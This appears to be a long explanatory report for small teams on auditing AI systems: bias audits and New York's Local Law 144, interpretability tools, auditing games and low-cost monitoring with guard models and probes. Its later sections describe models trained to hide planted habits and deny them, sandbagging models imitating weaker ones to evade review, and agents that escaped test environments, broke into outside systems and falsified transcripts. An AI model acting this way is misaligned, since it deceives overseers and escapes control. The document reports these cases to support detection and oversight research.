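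Names carry only part of what people reveal about themselves. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone, a bias that a test of names would miss. It also reviews an audit of models' advice in which names associated with Black women received the worst results across 42 prompt templates. A charity whose tenants write in several varieties of English should therefore vary both the names and the language in its test messages.

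### Why computing is rarely the obstacle

Gao and colleagues sent 48,048 applications to each model. Sending that many to Claude Sonnet 5.5 would cost about $50, assuming 500 input tokens and five output tokens per candidate. The requests in Vohra and Ravikiran's study would cost about $85, assuming 1,000 input tokens and ten output tokens each. Even a very small team could pay for audits of this size.

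The housing charity could run a smaller audit by writing 200 questions and sending each under two names. The answers would cost $3.20, and having GPT-6 Astra grade them for accuracy and helpfulness would cost $8.80. The charity should hide the names from the judge model, which may also be biased. If a tenth of the pairs got different grades, the same name would have to get the better grade in at least 15 of those 20 pairs before chance became an unlikely explanation. That is a gap of 5 percentage points. With 2,000 questions, a gap of 1.5 points would be enough. The model bill would rise to only $120, but at the rate of the furniture shop's test, writing the questions would take 160 hours and cost $9,600.

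An audit of real records uses even less computing, since a spreadsheet can calculate an impact ratio, but getting the data is much harder. Gerchick and colleagues examined 116 audits of hiring software and found that 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In several audits, the applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much these gaps could change the impact ratios. If *s* of a group's *a* known applicants succeeded, and another *x* applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*). Suppose 40 of 100 known women succeeded and 50 applicants didn't state their sex. The women's rate could be anywhere from 27% to 60%. If the men's rate is 50%, the women's impact ratio could be as low as 0.53. At the other extreme, the women's rate would be higher than the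 men's, and the men's ratio would be 0.83. These extremes assume that all the unknown applicants were women and that all of them failed or all succeeded, which is unlikely. Under this kind of assumption, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when the unknown applicants were assumed to have the same mix of groups as the known ones.

Demographic data has long been a problem for audits. *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020), an interview study of people who work on fairness, cites a survey in which most respondents wanted tools that could audit without each person's demographic details. Paired inputs partly meet that need. An employer that wants to compare real outcomes still has to ask applicants for those details, explain why, and keep the answers from whoever makes the decisions.

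Access to the software is another obstacle. Most employers lease their screening tools, and *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York employers, points out that employers and their auditors usually lack direct access to the vendor's internal systems and training data. An employer may still be able to submit fictitious applications through its own account, if the contract allows it. That is enough for a paired test, but not for finding what in the software causes a disparity.

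### What fairness toolkits leave undone

Fairlearn, Aequitas and AI Fairness 360 are free toolkits for measuring differences between groups. They are easiest to use on a table with one row per person, so a team testing a chatbot must first turn the chatbot's written answers into grades or decisions.

| Toolkit | What it supplies | What it leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn | Group metrics and methods for reducing disparities | Choosing the groups and metrics, and assembling the audit |
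| Aequitas | Checks of disparities against set thresholds | Deciding which thresholds make sense and what caused a disparity |
| AI Fairness 360 | 70 metrics and 10 methods for reducing bias | Choosing among them, and assembling the audit |

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) notes that Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 work mainly at the level of groups, so they give little help in explaining one applicant's rejection. AI Fairness 360 offers 70 metrics, according to *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025). That range is useful, but a beginner could try several metrics and report the most flattering. A team that only needs impact ratios can use a spreadsheet. Aequitas is a reasonable choice for a team with many groups to check, while Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 make more sense for a team that trains its own model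 and can change it.

Installing fairness-testing tools can also take time. *Bita* (2025), a paper on an assistant for fairness testing, cites evaluations of these tools that found broken dependencies, limited documentation and an assumption that users were experts in machine learning.

Interviews with auditors suggest that better metrics would solve only part of the problem. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 35 audit practitioners at 24 organisations and a catalogue of 390 tools. It found plenty of software for evaluating systems, but much less for discovering harms, communicating results or pressing for changes afterwards. Practitioners struggled to get good data and often built their own tools. The paper also cites a survey of 152 practitioners in which 62% used existing toolkits but only 7% followed a standard framework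 for the whole audit. Without a shared framework, two competent auditors could use the same software on the same system and produce results that can't be compared.

### New York City's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and notify candidates. The audit must report selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For software that scores candidates, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

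The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and in practice employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. For *Null Compliance*, 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law, since some may not have used such software, and others may have decided the law didn't apply to them or put the report where the students couldn't find it. The title refers to this uncertainty, which makes the true rate of compliance impossible to calculate.

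Other researchers also found few audits. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. *Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concludes that the law failed to create an effective auditing regime. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reports that the researchers found only about 20 employers with published audits.

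Employers had a reason not to publish audit results, because a disparity could help someone bring a discrimination case. Fines under Local Law 144 run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year and notes that a discrimination case could cost much more. A small employer may therefore need legal advice before it calculates anything, and that advice could easily cost more than the calculation.

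Published research on the law focuses on compliance and offers little guidance on prices, so a small employer has to ask several auditors for quotes. The law lets auditors pool records from several employers that use the same software, so a vendor can commission one audit for all its customers. A shared audit is cheaper for each employer but less informative, because the pooled records may include few or none of that employer's own decisions.

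In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller judged New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also tested the city's hotline, and 75% of their calls never reached the department.

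The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained a new commissioner, a larger budget, more staff and a research and analytics division. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools and customer-service chatbots. Both law firms sell advice on complying with such rules, so they have a reason to emphasise the risk, but a small employer would be unwise to count on enforcement staying as weak as it was in the law's first two years.

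### Small firms in Colorado and the European Union

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect. According to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026), a new law, SB 26-189, replaced it on 14 May 2026. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) describes the new law as narrower and says it applies from 1 January 2027. Advice that refers to the 2024 act is therefore out of date.

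The details were still changing in October 2026, when Colorado held a hearing on draft rules. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the state had published no quantitative estimate of what businesses would pay to comply. The Chamber lobbies for business and wants a delay of at least 12 months, but the objection is fair, since fixed compliance costs are hardest on small firms. The state's attorney general had said that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted, but Crenshaw points out that this promise isn't binding.

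The EU's AI Act classifies recruitment software as high-risk and requires that it be assessed for conformity with the rules and monitored in use. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes the act's obligations for high-risk systems as mostly self-regulatory, whereas New York requires an independent auditor. Self-regulation may save a small firm the auditor's fee, but its staff still have to do the work. Before paying a consultant, a firm should check current official guidance for the start dates and any concessions for small businesses.

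### Lawful audits that miss discrimination

Critics of Local Law 144 argue that an audit can meet every requirement and still miss discrimination, and Gerchick and colleagues found good evidence for this. The law allows test data when an employer has too few real records, and one audit used randomly generated applicant scores, which contain no information about how the software treats anyone. In another audit, the test data produced equal selection rates for every group.

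*Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) shows that the measure for scoring software, which compares the shares of each group scoring above the median, ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of each score above the median. The audit's impact ratio would be 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 18 of them are men, the women's impact ratio for interviews is 0.11. Filippi and colleagues worked for Holistic AI, which sells these audits and would have to calculate the measure they criticised.

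The audit that Local Law 144 requires also leaves out age and disability, so an employer could comply fully without checking for age discrimination. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge ruled in June 2026 that Workday, a large supplier of hiring software, must face claims of discrimination against older workers as well as Black and female applicants.

Low impact ratios need careful reading too. Of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. They also cite an earlier set of 13 reports in which 96% of 386 ratios were above that level. The two findings are compatible because those reports averaged about 30 ratios each, so if 4% of ratios are low, a typical report would contain about one. Some low ratios will reflect discrimination, and others will be chance results from small groups. The law lets auditors omit groups that make up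 less than 2% of the data, which avoids some chance results but leaves those groups unassessed.

Some auditors argue that calculating impact ratios should be only one part of an audit. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) treats checks of a company's governance and its own risk assessment as prerequisites for a rigorous analysis of those ratios. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, regard the law's tests as a minimum. Their auditing company, Eticas, built software to automate the tests and ran into problems with data reliability, the groups covered and the metrics themselves. Automation can lower an audit's price, but it doesn't solve the problem of missing data on applicants' race or sex.

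Another reply is that even a poor public audit is better than none, because outsiders can examine it. Gerchick and colleagues could expose the random scores only because the law required companies to publish something. This is a good argument for disclosure, but it doesn't justify telling applicants that a tool is free of bias, as some vendors have come close to doing.

A full governance review would make audits more thorough but harder for small employers to afford. Several improvements cost much less. The furniture shop could ask its vendor for results from the shop's own applicants, calculated at the cutoff score it uses to choose interviewees. It could publish the number of people in each group, the number whose group is unknown, and the range of impact ratios possible given those numbers. If its contract permits, it could also submit a few hundred paired applications, including some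 pairs that differ in age or in whether the applicant took a career break.

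## Which interpretability methods work without a large computing cluster?

A bias audit can show that a chatbot gives worse answers to tenants with certain names, but not why. Interpretability researchers look for the explanation inside the model. A small team can do some of this work on a single graphics card if it has access to the model's internals.

### What each level of access allows

Many interpretability methods need more than the text that a model's website shows its users. NDIF's *The Fabric*, an overview of a US research facility, notes that users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can send inputs and receive outputs but can't observe or alter the computation in between.

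| Access | What a team can do with it | Where an outsider gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Ask questions, compare answers, run an automated audit | Any product |
| Control of the raw prompt | Write the start of the model's answer, or make the model write the user's next message | Open-weight models and some providers |
| Token probabilities | Measure how likely a particular answer is without waiting for it to appear | Open-weight models and a few providers |
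| Activations and weights | Train classifiers on the activations, change them, or retrain the model | Open-weight models only |

A team that wants activations usually has to run the model itself or find someone who will run it for them.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of numbers. In Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model with 9 billion parameters, the list has 3,584 numbers. A single number rarely represents one idea. A sparse autoencoder approximates the list as a combination of a few features from a much larger set.

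Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe the two halves of the network. An encoder turns the activations *x* into feature strengths *f*, and a decoder uses those strengths to build an approximate copy, *x̂*:

*f* = σ(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

*x̂* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

Training sets the values of *W* and *b*. The function σ changes any feature strength below a learned threshold to zero. Each column of *W*₂ holds the direction of one feature, so the copy is a weighted sum of the directions whose features are active. Training minimises this loss:

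loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*‖*f*‖₀

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second is the number of active features multiplied by a penalty, *λ*. If *λ* is 0.001, 50 active features with an error of 0.10 give a loss of 0.15. If using only 30 features raises the error to 0.11, the loss still falls to 0.14, so training favours using fewer features.

The features come without labels, so researchers usually have a language model read passages that activate a feature, write a description, and then predict from the description which other passages will activate it. One feature in Google's newer set of autoencoders responds to words such as "defrauding" and "Nigerian Prince", and its label is "Online scams and fraudulent emails".

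### Why a full set is expensive

A university group can train a single autoencoder. At the speed Lieberum and colleagues report, training one with 131,000 features on 8 billion tokens takes about a day on eight of Google's older TPUv3 chips. Storing the activations from one location in Gemma 2 9B takes about 100 tebibytes of disk, but a team can instead regenerate them for each training run, which requires more computation.

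Repeating this throughout the model takes a lot of computing. A researcher who wants to trace how a feature in one layer affects later layers needs autoencoders for all of those layers. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers, and Lieberum and colleagues trained autoencoders of at least two sizes at three places in each layer, for a total of 126 places. Across three models they trained more than 400 autoencoders, or over 2,000 counting versions with different penalties. They stored about 20 pebibytes of activations and used over 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model.

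Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. If an H100 sustains 400 trillion operations a second, a fifth of that computation would take about 44,000 GPU-hours and cost roughly $170,000 at the $3.85 hourly rate used earlier. This estimate leaves out storage, failed runs and salaries.

Google DeepMind paid to train a set of autoencoders and released them under a licence that lets anyone reuse them with credit. Applying a trained autoencoder takes two matrix multiplications per token, which adds little to the computation needed to run the model. But whoever funds the training chooses which models to cover. Each autoencoder fits one place in one model, so a team that uses Gemma 4 or Alibaba's Qwen can't use a set made for Gemma 3.

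In December 2025, Google DeepMind released a second set, for all five sizes of Gemma 3 from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers every layer, whereas the first set covered only three layers of its 27-billion-parameter model. It also includes autoencoders adapted to the chat versions of the models, which are closer to what a product would use. The release includes transcoders, which imitate the computation inside a layer instead of copying its activations, so a researcher can follow how some features produce others. Transcoders that span all the layers at once exist only for the two smallest models. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the project stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as the first.

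### Neuronpedia and the National Deep Inference Fabric

Neuronpedia is a website where anyone can browse features without writing code. Its interactive demonstration of Gemma Scope 2 shows which words in a passage activate a feature. Its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tool describes activations in sentences, and works on one layer of Llama 70B and one layer of Gemma 27B. These descriptions can be wrong, according to Neuronpedia.

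Experiments on large open models need more hardware. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at the usual precision, so it needs at least two H100s, which cost $7.70 an hour. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), run by Northeastern University on a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, offers free remote access to large open models. It keeps models loaded and shares them among many researchers, so nobody has to reserve a machine for an experiment that takes less than a second.

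Researchers use NDIF through NNsight, a free Python library. They can write an experiment on their own computer using a small model, then run the same code remotely on a large model. NDIF also has a browser version, Workbench, for people who don't program. The remote computing is free for educational and research users who have a US affiliation or a US collaborator, and teams anywhere can run NNsight on their own hardware. Before designing a study around a particular model, a team should check whether NDIF has it loaded and what limits apply.

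### A study that one student could run

Suppose a student wants to know whether Gemma 3 4B internally represents that a user is asking for help with a scam, and whether a sparse autoencoder is the best way to detect this. The design below borrows from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

1. Write 600 requests. Half ask for help with a scam, such as an email that lures people to a fake parcel site. The others are harmless requests on the same subjects, such as a bank's warning about those emails. Set aside 200 for testing, 100 of each kind.
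2. Run the chat version of the model on each request and save the activations of the last token at layer 17, about halfway through.
3. Pass these through a Gemma Scope 2 autoencoder with 16,000 features. Using the 400 training requests, keep the 16 features whose average strength differs most between scams and harmless requests.
4. Train a simple classifier, logistic regression, on those 16 features and another directly on the activations. As a text-only comparison, ask the model whether each request involves a scam.
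5. Score all three on the 200 test requests.
6. Translate the test requests into another language and score them again.
7. Look up the 16 features on Neuronpedia to see what the first classifier relied on.

| Work | Student hours | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the tools and load the model | 8 | 2 |
| Write and check the requests | 16 | None |
| Record the activations | 2 | 1 |
| Train and compare the classifiers | 8 | None |
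| Translate the test and repeat it | 6 | 1 |
| Examine the features and write up | 10 | None |
| Total | 50 | 4 |

The model takes about 8 gigabytes of memory, so a single 16-gigabyte graphics card is enough. Even on a rented H100, the computing would cost about $15. These hours are estimates, and someone new to Python would need more.

A common score for such classifiers is the AUC, the chance that a classifier rates a random scam request above a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. With 100 requests of each kind, an AUC of 0.90 has a margin of error of about 0.04, so a gap of 0.02 between two classifiers may be due to chance.

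Released tools also allow exploratory work. For *Some observations about NLA explanations*, one person generated written explanations for 40,000 tokens in Gemma 3 12B, studied their errors, and published the explanations and the code.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler classifiers

The student should expect the classifier trained directly on the activations to do better than the autoencoder classifier. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two on 113 datasets with Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. For each dataset, they tried several methods and kept the one that did best on a validation set, as a practitioner might. They then measured whether including autoencoder classifiers among the options improved the final score.

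Kantamneni and colleagues found that, with plenty of balanced data, adding the autoencoder to the available methods slightly lowered the average final score, although it came out as the best option for 14 of the 113 datasets. They also found no average gain with little or unbalanced data, where autoencoders might have been expected to do better because a handful of meaningful features leaves less room for error. Ordinary logistic regression did better on average when they trained classifiers on mislabelled examples, and generalised better in most cases when they tested them in another language or on altered names.

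The autoencoder's feature labels did help explain one failure. A classifier meant to detect the phrase "living room" was also using a feature for scientific equipment, and it worked better in other languages when it used only the most relevant feature. But for several related uses, such as finding mislabelled data, Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results with simple methods.

Other researchers have reported successes. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and found that the choice of comparison explains part of the disagreement. Some autoencoder classifiers do well compared with a classifier that sees only the last token, but their advantage shrinks compared with one that uses the whole passage. In a test of controlling which language a model answers in, a direction taken directly from the activations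 scored 84.5 and one built from autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole gap.

A readable label is also weak evidence. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment in which autoencoders for models with randomised parameters sometimes scored about as well on interpretability as those for trained models. A label therefore needs testing on passages chosen to prove it wrong.

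If a researcher changes the feature strengths from *f* to *f*′ and replaces the original activations *x* with the decoder's output, the model also loses everything the autoencoder failed to copy. Using *x* + *W*₂(*f*′ − *f*) instead keeps that remainder, so any change in behaviour comes from the edit.

The best remaining argument for autoencoders is that they need no labelled examples. A list of active features might therefore reveal a problem that nobody had thought to train a classifier to find.

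### Searching for planted flaws

Auditing games test this argument directly. One group trains a flaw into a model, and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden habits, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to admit to these habits. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

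| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access it needs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Text | 35.5% |
| Summaries of Petri audits | Text | 30.9% |
| Starting the model's answer, with varied prompts | Raw prompt | 51.6% |
| Having the model write user messages, with varied prompts | Raw prompt | 53.2% |
| Continuing plain text, with varied prompts | Raw prompt | 58.0% |
| Adjusting activations towards honesty | Activations | 22.3% |

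Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. They helped in one case, a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation. The agent identified the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with autoencoder features, which pointed towards government and regulation. But with either of two prompting tools, the agent identified the bias in 15 runs.

Sheshadri and colleagues call the successful tools black-box because the tools don't read activations, but they still require more control than most products give. Customers of the furniture shop can't make its assistant continue a raw document, so an outsider's test through the chat window is closer to the conditions in the 35.5% row than to those in the 58% row. None of these tools raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points on the hardest models, which had learned their habit from example conversations and had the stronger training against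 confessing.

The agent may also have failed to use good evidence. The autoencoder found features about programming competitions in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent kept asking general coding questions. People might follow up such clues better. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier game in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective.

Internal access mattered more in a game about sandbagging, or hiding an ability during a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by researchers mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, describes how a team of three or four people spent 160 person-hours examining five models without retraining them. At $60 an hour, that is $9,600 of labour. The team couldn't reliably tell the sandbagging models from the honest ones. Reading transcripts failed because the sandbagging models had learned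 to imitate a weaker model. Classifiers trained on activations did better, but harmless quirks such as double negatives set off false alarms.

Retraining worked best, and a single correct worked example from the test was enough to restore the hidden ability in every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so it is better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Retraining requires permission to train the model, so being able to use it is another advantage of open weights.

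The two games probably produced different results because they tested different kinds of flaws. Most of the habits in *AuditBench* show up in text once someone finds the right prompt, while a good imitation of a weaker model leaves little evidence in the text. Both games used versions of one base model with deliberately planted flaws, and flaws that arise by accident may be easier or harder to detect. Finding no flaws is also weak evidence that a model is safe. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment but adds that failing to do so "tells us little".

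A small team can practise on the same flaws because Sheshadri and colleagues also released versions based on Qwen 3 14B, which takes about 28 gigabytes of memory and fits on one H100.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

The laboratories that developed these methods have become less interested in explaining models completely. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical safety problems. Anthropic's team followed on 3 December 2026. It now favours work likely to help safety within about 18 months over its long-running attempt to break a model into parts and describe how they all interact (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

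Lindsey's main reason is that a model's written reasoning may become a poorer guide to its behaviour. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic also needs to explain incidents in which its models attacked real systems or tried to conceal forbidden actions.

Outside investigators may have to rely mainly on transcripts, as they did after an incident at OpenAI. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test there escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, reports that investigators from two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days on site and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. It couldn't question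 the main model or examine its activations.

Anthropic's newer tools translate activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. Descriptions receive more reward when the rebuilt activation matches the original more closely. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the method to find cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but didn't mention it. Such tools now support Anthropic's monitoring of its products, though Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

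A small team can try the method, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and trained versions for several open models. The descriptions are easier to read than a list of features, but readers are also more likely to believe them when they are wrong. A description can contain false sentences even when the reconstruction is accurate, so the team has to check surprising claims another way, such as by changing the prompt.

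### From small open models to large closed ones

Interpretability methods carry over from one model to another better than findings do. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their autoencoders on three Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to the much more capable Opus 4.6, and the explanations became more informative during training on all three. Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results from models made by two companies. A student who improves a method on Gemma could therefore help a laboratory that has access to larger models.

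In *AuditBench*, tools that helped with some versions of Llama 3.3 70B made matters worse with others, even though the versions differed only in their extra training. It therefore isn't safe to assume that a result from Gemma will hold for Claude. Google DeepMind released autoencoders for its 27-billion-parameter model partly because some behaviours appear only in large models. Its interpretability team, as quoted by Henry, wrote that most existing techniques work poorly with large models, complex environments and long chains of reasoning, where many of the worst agent failures occur.

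Specific findings hardly carry over from one model to another. A scam feature found in Gemma 3 has no known counterpart in Claude Sonnet 5.5, and an outsider cannot look for one. The furniture shop would learn more about its assistant from another 50 test questions than from any study of Gemma. If it moved the assistant to an open-weight model, it could examine the same network its customers use, though it might have to train the autoencoder itself.

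## How can a system in use be monitored cheaply?

Monitoring an AI system after release costs money for as long as the product runs, and nearly everything a monitor examines is harmless.

Suppose a service handles a million conversations a month. Each is 2,000 tokens long, and the assistant writes half of them. A language model used as a monitor also needs 500 tokens of instructions and writes a verdict of 20 tokens. At the prices used earlier, the options cost roughly:

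| Method | What it requires | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and logs | The product's own records | Almost nothing after set-up |
| Reading 1,000 random conversations | Staff | $2,000 |
| A guard model with 4 billion parameters | The text and a graphics card | $53 if run in bulk |
| An activation probe | The activations of the monitored model | Under $1 |
| GPT-6 Luna reading everything | The text | $260 |
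| Claude Sonnet 5.5 reading everything | The text | $5,200 |

The guard's price is calculated for a fully used H100, so the real price would be higher. Only the second row of the table includes the cost of having people read what a monitor flags, which is often more than the cost of the monitor.

### Rules, logs and samples

The cheapest rules check what a system did. The furniture shop can alert a manager whenever the assistant issues a refund above the limit, or more refunds in a day than usual. The housing charity can log every record its chatbot opens and flag any that belongs to a different tenant. These rules are rarely wrong because they compare database entries.

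Rules that search for particular words make the same mistakes as keyword grading, but they are useful for finding exact strings, such as a phrase from the assistant's confidential instructions.

A random sample is best for finding common faults. If the chatbot gives the wrong deadline in 2% of conversations, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 20 examples and take about 33 hours to read at two minutes per conversation. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, the same sample has a 90% chance of containing none. A small random sample is still worth reading alongside any automatic monitor, because a team can discover what the monitor misses only by reading conversations it didn't flag.

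### Guard models

A guard model is a separate, usually small model that labels a user's message or an assistant's answer as safe or unsafe. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison run in partnership with NVIDIA, explains that a check on the user's message can often run alongside the main model. A check on the answer may have to hold back text that the user is waiting for. This delay hardly matters when the answer is short. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports a delay of 26 milliseconds for a guard with 0.3 billion parameters.

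The table below gives the memory each guard needs at the usual precision, and compressed versions need less. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes a guard with 3 billion parameters that checks text and images on a single 16-gigabyte graphics card.

The table's error rates come from two comparisons. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested 14 guards on 79,331 English prompts. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, compiled scores on six sets of model answers. Their measure, F1, combines precision (*P*, the share of flags that are correct) and recall (*R*, the share of harmful cases caught):

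F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

| Guard | Parameters | Memory | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | F1 on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 2.0 | 0.8 billion | 2 GB | Not tested | Not tested | 83.6 |
| Shieldstral | 3 billion | 6 GB | Not tested | Not tested | 82.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | 8 GB | 84% | 46% | 83.6 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 14 GB | 74% | 33% or 41% | 81.4 |
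| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 24 GB | 33% | 11% or 27% | 68.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 40 GB | 25% | 7% or 21% | 80.9 |

Some false-positive rates have two values because Harsh and colleagues report inconsistent results. The lower value follows from the precision and recall they report, and the higher one from their chart of errors.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard performed poorly in Harsh and colleagues' comparison and well in the other. About 85% of Harsh and colleagues' prompts came from a collection of web text labelled harmful or not by an automatic toxicity score, and a guard built to detect dangerous requests may reasonably pass a rude sentence. The model also applies the written policy its user supplies, so its score depends on that policy. In *Shieldstral* (2026), Mistral's technical report, it had the best F1 on a test of unfamiliar policies, at 94.1% compared with 91.3%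 for Shieldstral. However, it writes out its reasoning before each verdict, which makes it slower and more expensive to run than Shieldstral, whose verdict is a single token.

How strictly a team sets its guard can matter more than which guard it picks. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for borderline content. When Harsh and colleagues counted this label as unsafe, the model caught 84% of the harmful prompts and flagged 46% of the harmless ones. When they counted it as safe, these figures fell to 47% and about 7%. They prefer the first setting because they consider a missed harm worse than a false alarm. That choice is easier to defend in their test, where 55% of the prompts were harmful, than in a real product, where the same setting could flag hundreds of thousands of harmless conversations a month.

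The rate on ordinary traffic should be lower, since the harmless prompts in that test came from the same toxicity collection as most of the harmful ones. But rates were also high on another safety dataset. *Semalith v1.4* (2026), a report on a competing classifier, found that IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3 flagged 55% of 532 harmless examples from that dataset, while the competing classifier flagged 47%.

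A team can estimate the guard's false-positive rate for its own product in an afternoon by running it on 1,000 ordinary conversations. Since harm is rare, nearly every flag will be false. Ten flags would imply a rate of about 1%, with a plausible range of 0.5% to 1.8%.

Guards can also fail by classifying the prompt instead of the answer. Lenin and colleagues gave an early version of HaloGuard pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. It labelled both answers correctly in only 13.9% of pairs. This was because nearly all the unsafe answers in its training data were harmful from the first word, so it could do well by reacting to the prompt. They corrected this with 106,043 more examples. The charity could check for the same fault by writing 30 such pairs about domestic violence, where a guard that reacts to the topic would flag good advice.

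HaloGuard's final score probably overstates how well it works, because Lenin and colleagues designed the extra training data around mistakes the guard had made on the same six benchmarks. They excluded the exact test items, but a test on new material would be more convincing. Still, the scores of HaloGuard and the smaller Qwen3Guard models suggest that a guard doesn't have to be large. Training HaloGuard's English version took about 11 H100-hours, or $43 at the earlier rate. Most of the effort went into the 584,575 training examples.

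Guards that accept a written policy are the most useful for a small organisation, because its worst failures are rarely on a standard list of harms. The charity could use Shieldstral to check whether an answer tells a tenant to leave their home, but a caseworker would still need to decide whether that advice was correct.

Checking answers as the assistant writes them requires an always-on machine. Renting an H100 GPU for a full month costs about $2,770. When it runs HaloGuard on 64 conversations at once, it can check 2,705 tokens a second, about seven times the average load of the example service. A team that can wait until morning to learn about a problem can instead rent the GPU for an hour each night.

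### Activation probes

In the previous section, a student trained a simple classifier on a model's activations to detect scams. Used as a monitor, such a classifier is called an activation probe. A basic linear probe averages the activations over all the tokens in a conversation, giving a list of numbers *x̄*, and calculates:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *x̄* + *b*)))

Here *p* is the estimated probability that the conversation has the property the team is looking for. Training determines *b* and the weights *w*, one for each activation. The dot product *w* · *x̄* multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. If that sum plus *b* is 2, the probability is 88%, and if it is −2, the probability is 12%.

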